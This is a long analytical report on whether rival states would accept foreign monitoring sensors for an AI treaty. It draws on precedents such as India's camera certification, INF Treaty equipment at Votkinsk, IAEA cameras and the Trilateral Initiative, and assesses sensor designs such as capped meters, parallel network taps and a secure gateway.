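Officials met 17 Indian and foreign manufacturers on April 3, 2025, six days before the deadline. According to minutes that Reuters obtained, many of them said they were not ready and asked for more time. The government refused because the policy "addresses a genuine security issue". The South Korean company Hanwha warned that the industry would lose millions of dollars. The Indian branch of Infinova, a Chinese manufacturer, objected to sharing source code, retesting cameras after upgrades and undergoing several factory audits.

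The companies were right about the delays. The directorate's 15 laboratories could together handle 28 applications at a time, each for up to ten models. By May 28 there were 342 applications pending, about 12 times that capacity. The laboratories had completed testing for only 35 of them, only one of which was from a foreign company. One shopkeeper in New Delhi told Reuters that his revenue had fallen by about half in a month.

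#### How Chinese makers fared

Hikvision and Dahua together had about 30 percent of the Indian market when the rules took effect, while the Indian company CP Plus had 48 percent, according to Counterpoint. Officials told Xiaomi, another Chinese company, that the assessment of its cameras could not proceed without more registration details for two of its contract manufacturers in China. The laboratory said this requirement applied to applications from countries that share a land border with India, although the published rules contained no such condition.

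Indian press reports in the spring of 2026 went further, saying that officials had withheld certificates from Hikvision and Dahua and from cameras with Chinese chips. If those reports are right, India's tests had by then become an unannounced ban on these companies. Protectionism may have played a part, since CP Plus stood to gain and American and South Korean companies were also waiting for approval. But the treatment of Xiaomi suggests that Indian officials did not want to rely on laboratory results alone for cameras from China. A strict rule on parts would have been costly for Indian manufacturers too, since Counterpoint estimated that about 80 percent of the components in cameras sold in India came from China.

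### Applying the two conditions to a treaty sensor

Under Germany's condition, the host or a company it trusted would supply the software that configures and operates the sensor, so the inspecting side could not send the device commands or updates. This would greatly reduce the host's fear of sabotage, but it could destroy the inspecting side's confidence, because the host's software could make the sensor measure less often or report a false number. A small sealed part of the device could preserve some of that confidence by signing each measurement before the host's software handled it, though the host would then want to examine the sealed part. India's condition would be easier to apply. The inspecting side would hand over the design, the code and some sample units for the host's laboratories to certify. The inspecting side would give up less this way because the host would not control the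 sensor's readings, but the host's engineers would learn the device's weaknesses and might use them to deceive the inspecting side. They could also alter a unit while they had it, so the samples should never go into service. India's backlog suggests that a host could also keep sensors out for years by testing them slowly, without ever refusing one. An agreement would need a deadline for the tests and a rule about what happens if the host misses it.

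## Foreign monitoring equipment that rival states have accepted

In October 1988, Soviet inspectors began using Soviet-made electronics to monitor traffic leaving a rocket plant at Magna, Utah. American inspectors had been working outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk since July. Neither government would probably have bought a phone network from the other, but both accepted this equipment because it came with a treaty they wanted. Other states have let an international agency put cameras and seals in their nuclear plants, and Russian and American scientists have worked together on instruments for measuring classified weapons plutonium. A state that bans a rival's vendors might therefore still accept its sensors.

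### The gates of two missile plants

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the permitted SS-25. Satellites could not show which missile was inside a closed railcar, so the treaty let the United States keep up to 30 inspectors at the factory gate day and night. No earlier arms agreement between the two countries had put a weapons plant under 24-hour inspection, according to an official history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. Almost all the rights were reciprocal, so the Soviet Union could do the same at the American plant in Magna, which had made motors for the banned Pershing II.

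Each side supplied its own equipment. The Americans brought infrared beams that measured passing vehicles, video cameras, computers and an X-ray machine. The Soviets brought television cameras, infrared and magnetic sensors, and a prefabricated control center that arrived by air. According to FAS, American officials inspected the Soviet buildings at the airport, and American escorts then helped install the wiring and monitoring equipment. The United States thus accepted Soviet cameras at a rocket plant in 1988, although today's FCC rules might not allow a Chinese camera to be used to monitor an American data center.

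The two governments set the terms in the December 1989 *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, which lists the equipment down to the printers' model numbers. The inspecting side could replace an item only with a similar one that the host had agreed to. At least ten days before each delivery, it had to send an inventory identifying every major item and where it would go. The host could examine the shipment, watch the installation and testing, and read the manuals. Any device found to be capable of something unrelated to the treaty had to leave the country.

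These terms gave the host a strong veto, but the veto depended on what a device could do. The Soviet Union could not reject a camera just because an American company had made it. Australia's test for 5G suppliers instead depends on who can give the vendor orders.

The Soviets also had some control over the inspectors' communications. They provided the two direct phone lines between the Votkinsk gate and the American embassy in Moscow. The inspectors' handheld radios could work on only one agreed frequency, and the Soviets could check them at any time. But inspectors could send faxes and take papers to the embassy every week, and the Soviets had no right to search those papers. The Soviets put stricter limits on what the monitoring equipment could collect than on what inspectors could carry out of the site.

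The equipment stood outside the factory fence, so it revealed little about how the plant worked. In return for accepting it, the Soviet Union got its own inspectors at Magna and the removal of the Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which could have hit Soviet targets within minutes.

### The dispute over CargoScan

The X-ray machine at Votkinsk, called CargoScan, came closer to military secrets. A cable pulled each missile railcar past a narrow beam, and the machine built an image in which each dot covered about 7 millimeters. Inspectors used the image to measure the missile's second stage and confirm that it did not belong to an SS-20. The same beam could have shown them other parts of the missile, which they had no reason to see under the treaty.

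The memorandum limited the image to the cylindrical part of the second stage, about three meters long, with small margins. The Soviets could shield the rest of the missile, measure the beam with their own instruments, and place radiation detectors on the railcar to check where the beam had reached. If the beam had gone too far, the inspectors had to erase the image while the Soviets watched, then scan the missile again. Both sides signed the paper copies of the final image. The Soviet Union did not have to trust the American company that built the machine, because it could check much of what the machine did every time it ran.

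A serious dispute arose despite these rules. Soviet officials had to approve the technical documents, equipment and operating procedures before scanning could begin, according to FAS. The Americans installed the X-ray source in January 1990 and declared the system ready. In late February the Soviets raised objections about X-ray safety, joint operating procedures and the storage of data on magnetic tape. The American site commander replied that the memorandum already authorized the system.

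On March 1 a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant, and the Soviets refused to have it scanned. The two sides agreed to keep it in a building inside the American compound while their governments discussed the dispute. On the evening of March 9, the Soviets announced that they were taking it away. The Americans photographed the railcar and had the missile's canister opened to look inside. Two more missiles left that day after a manual inspection, also without a scan. The US secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister.

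Both governments then sent experts to Votkinsk. After five days they agreed on technical and operating changes that met the Soviet concerns and still let CargoScan do what the memorandum allowed. It was scanning railcars by the end of March, according to FAS. Lifflander (2015) calls the episode a rare low point in the treaty's implementation. Neither side wanted to lose the treaty over the scanner. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), from the United Nations research institute UNIDIR, argues that success in settling such disputes often depends more on politics than on technology, above all on how committed the parties are to arms control.

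The treaty also let inspectors look inside a limited number of canisters each year, so they could still check a missile when the machine was unavailable. An AI agreement would need a similar backup, since a large amount of computing could go undetected during a few weeks without readings.

### The last-access problem

The last-access problem arises whenever a device needs both certification by the host and authentication by the inspecting side. Whichever side handles the device last could alter it, and the other side cannot be sure that it hasn't. The host could make a sensor give false readings, or the inspecting side could add a transmitter.

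The INF governments faced it with a neutron detector that American inspectors used at Soviet missile bases. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so the neutrons coming through their canisters formed different patterns. The inspectors could use these patterns to distinguish the missiles without opening every canister. The memorandum set out the following procedure:

1. The Americans brought three detectors of an agreed type. The Soviets chose one to buy and had 30 days to study it before saying whether they would allow the others.
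2. The Soviets then examined the other two with the Americans present. They could partly dismantle the detectors but not damage them, and they had to finish within five days.
3. The Americans could test the detectors afterward to make sure that they still worked properly.
4. The detectors went into containers with American locks and seals, inside a storeroom that neither side could enter alone.
5. Before each inspection, the Americans had up to four hours to check the containers and detectors. If they found tampering or a fault in all of them, they could use a new detector, which the Soviets had at most 12 hours to examine.

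The Soviets could study in private only a detector that the inspectors would not use. The Soviets chose that detector themselves, so the Americans could not steer them toward a harmless one. The deadlines also kept the Soviets from blocking the detectors by examining them slowly, which is a danger with India's camera tests.

This procedure would be harder to apply to a large number of treaty sensors. If a supplier tampered with 1 percent of a large batch, a host that took apart 300 units at random would have about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one bad one. If the supplier tampered with only ten units in a million, the chance would be about 0.3 percent. Harack and colleagues write that random checks may work well if an attacker must alter many devices, but cannot protect a facility that a single altered device could compromise. They also know of no way to check a finished advanced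 chip fully without destroying it, so the host might miss a bad unit even in its sample, though much simpler chips are easier to inspect.

### Cameras and seals from an international agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has more than a thousand cameras at nuclear sites. It buys them from commercial makers and owns them, so a host does not have to accept a device that belongs to a rival government. The cameras encrypt and digitally sign their pictures. Many store the pictures until an inspector visits, and some send them to the agency's headquarters in Vienna if the host agrees.

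Inspectors close a container or door with the agency's traditional metal seal, which transmits nothing. The inside of the seal's cap has a unique pattern of marks, which the agency photographs beforehand. When inspectors remove the seal, they take it back to Vienna and compare the marks with the photograph. The host can see that the seal has no electronics, and the agency can detect a substitute, so certification and authentication hardly conflict. But the seal can show only whether someone has opened the container or door.

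Some of the cameras work close to commercial or military secrets. In 2004, Brazil put panels around the centrifuges in a new uranium enrichment plant to hide their design from inspectors. The agency eventually agreed to verify the plant mainly by checking what went into and came out of the hidden area. Hosts like Brazil accept inspection partly because it gives them access to civilian nuclear trade, and partly because their neighbors have to accept it too.

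In June 2021, attackers damaged a workshop at Karaj, Iran, that made centrifuge parts, along with some of the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) cameras there. Iran removed the cameras and suggested that the attackers might have exploited them. The IAEA rejected the idea, but in December it agreed to let Iranian security officials examine a sample camera, with inspectors present, before it installed new ones. This certification took place under pressure, but it got the cameras back into use. The following June, Iran took down 27 IAEA cameras in a dispute over its nuclear program, which shows that a host can accept monitoring equipment for years and then remove it when relations deteriorate.

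Besides using cameras, the agency compares a state's own reports with its inspectors' findings and with outside sources such as news and satellite pictures (Krawec 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). Its earlier system concentrated on the sites states had declared and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, and governments strengthened the system as a result.

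The states that matter most for AI have accepted less monitoring than Brazil or Iran. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes the United States, Russia and China as nuclear powers, so it does not require them to accept IAEA inspections. They have offered the agency access to civilian sites they chose themselves. This shows that they can tolerate international cameras in some industrial plants, but they have kept the cameras out of their weapons programs.

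### Test ban stations in China, Russia and the United States

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 relies on about 300 stations that monitor the ground, sea and air for explosions or sample the air for radioactive material. It assigns more than 30 stations and laboratories each to the United States and Russia, and about a dozen to China. The hosts own and operate the stations on their soil, though they may buy the instruments abroad. A secretariat in Vienna sets the technical standards, receives the data and shares it with all member states. Under the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*, the secretariat also gives hosts technical help, and separate agreements set out how it and the hosts will cooperate.

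Host countries own the stations, which largely removes their fear of a foreign backdoor. The stations digitally sign their data so that the inspecting side can detect any later change. The signature cannot show whether someone has tampered with the instrument itself, but a host that tampered with one station could not be sure of hiding a large explosion, because many stations in several countries would record it. Sensors in AI data centers would lack this protection, because a power meter in Shanghai does not measure power use at a data center in Beijing.

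The stations are also less intrusive than sensors in a data center would be. They record vibrations, sounds and particles from far away, and the host gets data from all the other stations in return. China still moved slowly, and the secretariat did not approve the first station there until December 2016, 20 years after the treaty opened for signature. The network operates even though the treaty has never taken effect. The United States and China have not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. States evidently don't always need a treaty in force before they accept monitoring.

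An earlier agreement on nuclear testing brought foreign instruments much closer to a bomb. In 1988 the Soviet Union let Americans bury a cable near a nuclear device at its Semipalatinsk test site, and Soviet monitors took measurements at an American test in Nevada. The Americans measured how quickly the explosion crushed the cable, which let them estimate the explosion's power, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Denies It Violates the INF Treaty* (2020). The two sides used the results to agree on further verification measures. The United States then ratified the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits the size of underground tests, in December 1990. Each host admitted a rival's instrument to one of its most sensitive sites, but only for a single test that it planned for the purpose.

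### Measuring secret plutonium

The conflict between certification and authentication was sharpest in the Trilateral Initiative, a joint effort by the United States, Russia and the IAEA from 1996 to 2002. Its purpose, according to Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative*, was to let the agency verify plutonium and uranium from weapons while they were still in a secret form. The two governments would promise never to put the material back into weapons. Each would gain evidence that the other was keeping the promise, and both could show the rest of the world that they were disarming.

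The agency normally measures nuclear material as precisely as it can. But precise readings from a warhead part can reveal how the weapon works, and the agency's inspectors come from many countries, including some that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (Shea 2001) notes that the owners could process the material until it no longer revealed anything. The initiative's participants sought a way to begin inspections sooner.

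Its scientists proposed an information barrier. The inspectors' instrument would measure the radiation from a closed container and check a few agreed properties, such as whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was of weapons quality, and whether there was more than a set amount. The inspectors would see only a yes or a no for each, typically as a green or red light. The instrument would keep the detailed measurements inside a shielded enclosure and delete them. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) reports that American, Russian and IAEA experts had been developing such instruments since December 1997.

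A host would want to build the instrument itself, or at least to examine every part. It would also want the instrument to have no memory that could store a measurement and no connection that could transmit one. Once the instrument had measured a real warhead part, the host would treat the instrument as secret too and might never let inspectors open it or take it home, so the host would be the last to have access to it.

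The barrier that protected the host's secrets would also keep inspectors from seeing the detailed measurements, so they could not confirm that a green light was correct. A dishonest host could build an instrument that always showed green.

Several measures partly solve this problem. Inspectors can test the instrument on plutonium that is not secret, including samples that should produce a red light. The host can supply several copies and let the inspectors choose one to use and another to take apart. Both sides can seal the working copy between measurements. A hidden switch could still make the instrument give correct readings during tests and false ones afterward, so the designers have a strong reason to keep it simple enough for both sides to understand completely.

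Russian scientists built a full prototype with American support and demonstrated it in 2009, seven years after the initiative ended. New leaders had taken office in both countries, and in Shea's account they "decided to end the effort, call it a success, and walk away". Shea and Rockwood point out in *Nuclear Disarmament* that governments could still use the initiative's draft agreement, but neither country ever placed secret warhead material under this kind of monitoring. The case shows that rivals can design an instrument together even when the secrets involved are extremely sensitive, but it is much weaker evidence that they would agree to install one.

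### How far these cases apply to AI

Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable difficulties of verifying an AI treaty would be no worse than those governments managed in nuclear arms control. He notes that states accepted foreign inspectors and equipment near nuclear secrets, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. His conclusion depends on researchers first developing secure and affordable ways to inspect AI hardware. It also concerns monitoring functions built into AI chips, which raise somewhat different problems from separate sensors.

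No government has certified foreign monitoring equipment on the scale that one sensor per AI chip would require. Votkinsk had one gate with a road and a rail line, and a few dozen people could watch all the American equipment there. The test ban network has about 300 stations worldwide. Monitoring only the power supply to a whole building would be closer to what states have done before.

Most of the nuclear devices also measured something simple. An inspector at Votkinsk needed the length and diameter of a missile stage, which revealed little else. A network tap would copy the data that the host wanted to protect, much like the warhead instruments, which needed an information barrier and never went into use. An analog sensor is more like the equipment at the factory gates, but it would sit much closer to valuable machinery. A badly designed sensor on a power line could stop a row of AI chips,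 whereas a faulty gate camera might have delayed a truck.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that one cluster of chips may serve commercial customers, permitted research and intelligence agencies at the same time, which makes it hard to monitor compliance without also learning about the cluster's other work. An inspecting side could also store seemingly harmless readings and analyze them years later with better AI. Records of when a cluster was busy might then reveal how often a company trains models and how quickly a country could mobilize its computing. Daley wants the host to be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. At Votkinsk, the Soviets could do much of this by watching inspectors erase images and by signing the copies that remained. Such checks would be much harder with a continuous stream of power readings from thousands of racks.

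The closest precedents are between Washington and Moscow. China took no part in the INF Treaty or the Trilateral Initiative, and it has never let American inspectors run their own equipment at the gate of a missile plant. It has accepted stations that monitor the nuclear test ban, which it owns, and IAEA inspections at civilian sites that it offered. These are a useful start, but an American sensor in a Chinese data center would go well beyond them.

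### What a refusal would cost

Britain could ban Huawei from 5G and still have a phone network, but a state that refuses every treaty sensor its rival could trust may have no other way to get the agreement's benefits. If a valuable agreement depended on foreign sensors, governments would therefore probably be more willing to accept them than their bans on vendors suggest.

The CargoScan dispute supports this argument. The Soviet Union had real objections to the machine and let three missiles leave without a scan. But a lasting refusal would have endangered a treaty that removed American missiles from Europe, and the Soviets accepted a compromise within weeks. Having much to lose from refusal also helps explain why the United States still lets its data centers use Chinese optical transceivers and why China has let in some of Nvidia's H200 chips.

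The argument works only if both governments want the agreement enough. Daley recalls that in early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work and never reached a complete ban. Later that year they signed a treaty that left out underground tests, the kind that would have required inspections. Governments negotiating over AI could likewise leave out whatever they could not verify without sensors. For example, they might limit the construction of large data centers, which satellites can see, and leave the work inside them unregulated.

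A state's interest can also fade. American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk under a later treaty, START, until that treaty expired in December 2009. Russia did not want the monitoring to continue, and the next treaty left it out. With AI, the leading country may have the least reason to accept sensors. If its government believes a small lead could become permanent, it may prefer to hide its own work, even if that means it can't watch a weaker rival. Baker also thinks governments currently give AI security a fairly low priority, so they would tolerate less intrusion for an AI treaty than for a nuclear one, though this could change as the dangers become more pressing.

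Governments can accept less intrusive equipment first. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones, and the United States and the Soviet Union tried inspections on intermediate-range missiles before applying them to long-range ones. A host government could begin with power meters at a few less sensitive data centers, where it would gain little by refusing and could learn whether the inspecting side kept to the rules.

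## Sensor designs meant to meet the objections

Even a small trial with power meters would need a device that passes both certification and authentication. Researchers have proposed three ways to do this. The two sides could vet a single simple device together, each install their own device and compare the results, or connect the parts of a device so that each side can watch the parts it distrusts. No government has installed any of these, and the last two were designed for network taps, which raise harder problems than power meters.

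### One device that both sides vet

Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same device, with a public design that is as simple as possible. A joint team might draw up the design. If everyone uses it, a government that hides a weakness in it also puts its own data centers at risk, because a rival might find the weakness too.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for secure processors that would sit beside AI chips, describes how rivals might review such a design. Each side would give the other its design documents and source code, and its engineers would go through every decision with the other side's experts. The experts would investigate any suspicious choice that nobody could justify. This review would go further than Britain's review of Huawei, in which British engineers could read the company's code but had little power to change it.

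Publishing the design would also let outsiders look for flaws. Harack and colleagues propose large rewards for anyone who finds a serious one, since the United States and China might miss something even if they worked together. One expert Baker and colleagues interviewed knew of a security laboratory that does about 90 percent of its attack testing on open hardware, because such hardware is easier to study and its makers are more willing to fix it.

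Delivered units may not match the design, even if the design is good. The host would therefore oversee manufacturing and assembly, scan the finished devices and take apart a few chosen at random. The inspecting side would rely on tamper-evident enclosures. Ansari thinks tamper evidence is the right standard for AI hardware, as it is for the IAEA's seals, and that the parties should not insist on devices nobody can tamper with. Tamper evidence reduces the last-access problem but does not remove it.

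The host would also cut the device off from the internet and limit how much data it sends out and what that data contains, because the host's inspectors may have missed something.

### What chip inspection can miss

Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, reviewed ways to check a chip from its design through to the factory, and found that no single technique gives enough protection. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, draw on that review to list several attacks open to a highly capable adversary:

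- Chip designers often buy ready-made blocks of circuitry from other companies, and one of those blocks could contain a hidden function.
- A factory could alter the chemical treatment of a few transistors, which changes how the chip behaves while its layout still looks correct.
- Someone could replace the piece of silicon inside the chip's package with a different one.

These attacks get past different checks. A careful review of the design might catch the bad block but would not catch changes the factory made later. Pictures of the chip's wiring could miss the altered transistors, and finding one sample clean does little to show whether someone swapped the silicon in another unit.

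Ilhan and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest for the chips that could do the most harm. They also recommend that neutral authorities do some of the checking and that manufacturers have ways to share data without revealing trade secrets. For a treaty sensor, the strictest checks should apply to any chip that reads the host's traffic or can interrupt its power.

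Engineers can reliably photograph the circuits of a single-layer chip with large features, according to Harack and colleagues. But nobody knows how to prove that two leading AI chips are identical, and it is unclear where the limit lies between these two cases. Baker and colleagues say that checking a scanned chip layout against the design files it is supposed to match is also an unsolved problem.

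Most sensors do not need advanced chips, so factories with older equipment could make them, perhaps with engineers from both sides present, and fewer trade secrets would be at risk. An old, slow chip is good enough for a power meter but may not be for a network tap, which has to keep up with the traffic it reads. This is one reason to look for designs that do not require both sides to trust the same chip.

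### How much a capped device could leak

Limiting how much data a sensor can send protects the host even if inspectors missed a backdoor. For example, the sensor might be allowed to send only one hash a minute. A hash is a short string, often 32 bytes long, that a program computes from a piece of data. Any change to the data almost certainly changes the hash, and nobody can recover the data from the hash.

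In the worst case, a malicious device would replace every hash with 32 bytes of stolen material. There are 1,440 minutes in a day, so it could send out

1,440 × 32 = 46,080 bytes a day,

or about 46 kilobytes. A large AI model might take up one terabyte, which is a trillion bytes. At that rate, the device would need almost 22 million days to leak it, or some 59,000 years.

This is reassuring about the theft of a whole model but much less so about small secrets. A strong encryption key is also 32 bytes long, so it would fit in one message. If spies had already copied an encrypted model another way, that message could let them read it, so the host should keep its keys away from any link or chip that the sensor can observe.

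The amount of data that could leak also grows with the number of sensors. In a data center with 100,000 chips and one sensor per chip, the same cap would let out 4.6 gigabytes a day. If each sensor could send a different part of the model, together they could leak it in about seven months. The cap should therefore apply to the whole site. Equipment inside the building could combine each minute's hashes into a single hash, and only that hash would leave. The inspecting side could later ask for the individual hashes it wanted to check.

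A cap also works only if the host controls every route by which data can leave the device. A radio hidden in the casing would get around it, and so would a memory chip that a technician collected during repairs. A cap doesn't limit sabotage either, because a device can short-circuit a power line or stop working on a set date without sending anything.

Power meters also need a limit on detail. Harack and colleagues warn that someone who measured an AI chip's power draw 1,000 times a second could extract data from the model running on it, even with the chip's confidentiality features switched on. They do not think this is feasible with aggregated readings. The meter could add up its readings over a minute or more and discard the individual ones, and the host would need to confirm that it did so.

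### Parallel devices that must agree

Harack and colleagues also ask what to do if no network tap is both fast enough for the job and simple enough for both sides to trust. One possibility, which they leave as an open question, is for the host and the inspecting side to each build a tap and attach it to the same link. Both taps would hash the traffic, but only the host's would keep a copy of it.

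Each hash would be a cryptographic commitment, which ties the host to a particular set of data without revealing it. Months later, the inspecting side could pick a hash and ask for the data behind it to be checked. The host would deliver the data to a data center that both sides had secured, where programs would test it without showing it to the inspectors. If the host delivered altered data, its hash would not match the original.

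This would largely solve both sides' problems. The inspecting side would get its hashes from a tap it had built, and the host could compare each hash with its own. The traffic completely determines the correct hash, so the tap could not slip in a stolen key without causing a mismatch. The host would have to keep each hash in the building until it had made the comparison, though, or it might discover the theft only after the key had gone.

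If the two hashes differed, each side could blame the other's device. Harack and colleagues suggest adding a third tap from a credible third party, with an automatic alert to everyone when the results differ. The device whose hash didn't match the other two would then be the likely cause of the mismatch, unless two of the three suppliers were working together.

Identifying the culprit would still leave the cause unexplained. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya points out that a mismatch could come from an attempt to cheat or from a cosmic ray flipping one bit. A cheating party could pass off a violation as a malfunction, but if the inspecting side treated every malfunction as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse. He wants the parties to learn from tests which faults are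 common and to agree in advance on steps for investigating the rest.

Matching hashes would not work well for power meters. Two good meters on the same cable give slightly different readings, and any difference produces a completely different hash. The two sides could accept readings that were close enough, but a malicious meter could then hide a message in the last digits. A single vetted meter with a strict cap looks like the better choice.

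### A gateway without jointly trusted chips

Cankaya and colleagues propose a much more detailed design for network traffic. Their Secure Gateway Device would sit where a data center's internal network connects to outside networks. It is meant to stop a host from secretly sending out the results of undeclared AI work, without revealing the host's data to the inspecting side.

The design depends on passive optical splitters, which give a second party a copy of the signal in a fiber and contain no chip that could hide a backdoor. An optical isolator, also a simple part, lets light through in only one direction, so the party receiving the copy can't use its fiber to interfere with the original signal.

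Traffic would pass through the gateway as follows:

1. Equipment at the entrance removes the encryption that protected the traffic on its way to the data center. The gateway receives the readable data and passes it on to the AI servers. Traffic going out takes the same route in reverse.
2. The two sides generate random numbers together. Each side's device picks a number and commits to it with a hash, and then both reveal their numbers and combine them. Neither side can choose the result, because it must commit before it sees the other's number.
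3. A component called an active warden uses these random numbers to overwrite parts of each packet's header, the label that directs a packet of data across the network. Senders can normally choose some of these values freely, and a host could hide messages in its choices. Both sides watch the warden's output through splitters to check that it used the agreed numbers.
4. The warden holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that nobody can signal through the gaps between them.
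5. The inspecting side's processor computes a hash for each group of packets and sends only the hashes to the inspecting side over a separate fiber. A splitter on that fiber gives the host a copy, which it compares with its own calculation.
6. Before they leave, the hashes pass through a timing device that the host controls. This prevents the inspecting side's processor from signaling through small delays. Another splitter lets the inspecting side confirm that the host has not changed the hashes.

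The two sides therefore never have to trust the same processor. Each relies on chips it chooses and on glass parts that both can examine. Cankaya and colleagues chose this approach because of the chip attacks that Ilhan and colleagues describe.

The audits work much as they would with parallel taps. For each randomly chosen hash, computers in a secure facility repeat the AI work that the host says produced the underlying data. With 3,200 random checks, the inspecting side would have about a 96 percent chance of catching a host that misreported one record in a thousand, regardless of the total traffic.

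#### What the gateway cannot guarantee

The gateway must be the only way for data to leave. A host could cheat by sending data out through a hidden radio, the power lines or even heat. Cankaya and colleagues rely on guards, cameras and inspections to prevent this, and assume that the secure facility for repeating the work already exists.

The design targets results leaving the building, so it would not directly detect forbidden work inside. For example, a host might train a banned model and then use it in the same data center. Detecting that would require other evidence, such as data from taps between the servers or a comparison of the declared work with the total work the chips could have done.

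The AI's answers leave a bigger gap. When a computer repeats an AI calculation, tiny differences in arithmetic can change the words that come out, so auditors have to tolerate some mismatches. A host could use that tolerance to hide information in ordinary-looking answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each token, which is a word or part of one, could carry about 0.1 bits of hidden information. If the host controlled every answer, a cluster of 200,000 chips running at full capacity could send out 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

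Software that always produces exactly the same answer to the same input would close much of this gap. The Chinese company DeepSeek has released such software for one of its leading models, reportedly with little loss of speed. Until hosts have to use similar software, the gateway will be better at protecting their secrets than at proving their compliance.

The host's secrets would not be completely safe either, because an attacker can guess what went into a hash even though nobody can reverse it. If each hash covered only one token from a vocabulary of 200,000, the inspecting side could compute all 200,000 possible hashes in advance and match them against the host's traffic. Cankaya and colleagues would prevent this by putting at least ten tokens into each message or by hashing many packets together.

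The flow of hashes is also far too large for a cap to help. In the paper's most demanding case, with one hash per packet in a data center of 100,000 chips, the gateway would send the inspecting side 6.4 gigabytes of hashes a second. If it sent stolen data instead, it could leak a one-terabyte model in less than three minutes. Hashing larger groups of packets would reduce the flow, but it would still be far above 32 bytes a minute. The host would have to check every hash, and a failure in its checking equipment could be very damaging.

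#### Cost and testing

Nobody has built the gateway. The only test so far is a Python simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits a second, roughly 2,500 times as much. Other researchers, however, have built wardens that run at that speed. The German stock exchange, Deutsche Börse, already uses dozens of fast network taps to record exactly when messages pass.

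Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with the parts costing less than the labor. One AI server, a gateway and a server for the audits would be enough for a first test. The host of the 100,000-chip data center would have to store at most 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year. The disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the price of such a data center, and better data management could greatly reduce this cost.

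The parts could also be ready sooner than new AI chips. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough. Cankaya wants a system that operators can add to existing data centers within weeks or months, for less than 10 percent of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1 percent. These are still only targets, because security specialists still have to test a working device by attacking it.

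Extending the design to the links between AI chips would be harder. A splitter weakens the signal, and Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* leaves open whether those links would then need amplifiers. An amplifier is a powered component, so the two sides would have to vet it too. The paper also lists the mass production of secure taps as an open question.

### Which objections each design answers

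Governments in the earlier cases excluded equipment for four main reasons that better engineering might address. They feared that a foreign state could direct the maker, that the maker could change the product through updates, that nobody could verify its code, and that they would come to depend on a foreign supplier.

Australia's 5G decision and much of the American case against Kaspersky were based on the risk that a foreign government could direct a vendor. A jointly vetted device reduces this risk because the host watches the factory and caps the device's output, which leaves the maker less freedom. But the host might still miss something that a foreign government had ordered the maker to hide. Parallel taps and the gateway offer more protection against spying, because the host checks what the rival's device sends. Cankaya's working draft makes an assumption close to Australia's, that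 neither side should ever trust a chip it did not make at home, even after inspecting it.

The law may favor designs that protect the host less well against spying. If both sides share a design, the host's own factories could build the vetted device, provided the inspecting side could authenticate it. Such a device might comply with American rules on Chinese components or with China's preference for domestic products. Parallel taps and the gateway protect the host best against spying, but each needs a processor that the inspecting side trusts, which in practice probably means one made by the rival or its allies. A host might therefore need a legal exemption to use them.

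None of the three arrangements needs an update channel. Cankaya wants taps with fixed logic that nobody can reprogram, and would put the software that checks compliance in the separate audit facility. The parties could then change the rules of an agreement without modifying any device in the data center. The host would still have to examine each new version of the audit software, but the facility could limit its output to a short answer in an agreed format.

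Britain's biggest problem with Huawei was code it could not verify. A vetted device would avoid most of this problem by running a short, fixed program. With parallel taps or the gateway, the host could detect a false hash without reading the rival's code, so it would not have to match source code to the running software. It would still have to inspect the hardware for radios and anything that could cause physical damage.

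These designs handle sabotage less well than the other parts of the foreign-direction problem. All of the data center's outside traffic passes through the gateway's warden, so customers lose their connection if the warden fails. The host could reduce this risk by building the warden itself, since the inspecting side can check the warden's output through a splitter. If the rival's hash processor worked only from a split copy of the traffic, its failure would stop the hashes but not the service. Devices cut off from the internet could still receive outside commands, however, because a tap reads whatever customers send. A rival could hide a trigger in an ordinary question to the AI, and Cankaya and colleagues do not try to block incoming hidden messages.

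China's fear of depending on American suppliers is easier to address. A public design would let Chinese companies make their own vetted devices and spare parts. With parallel taps or the gateway, China would supply its own half of the equipment but would still need the United States to keep the other half working. The agreement could require that AI chips keep running when a rival's device fails, with human inspectors taking the device's place until a replacement arrives. Otherwise the United States could halt Chinese AI work by withholding repairs.
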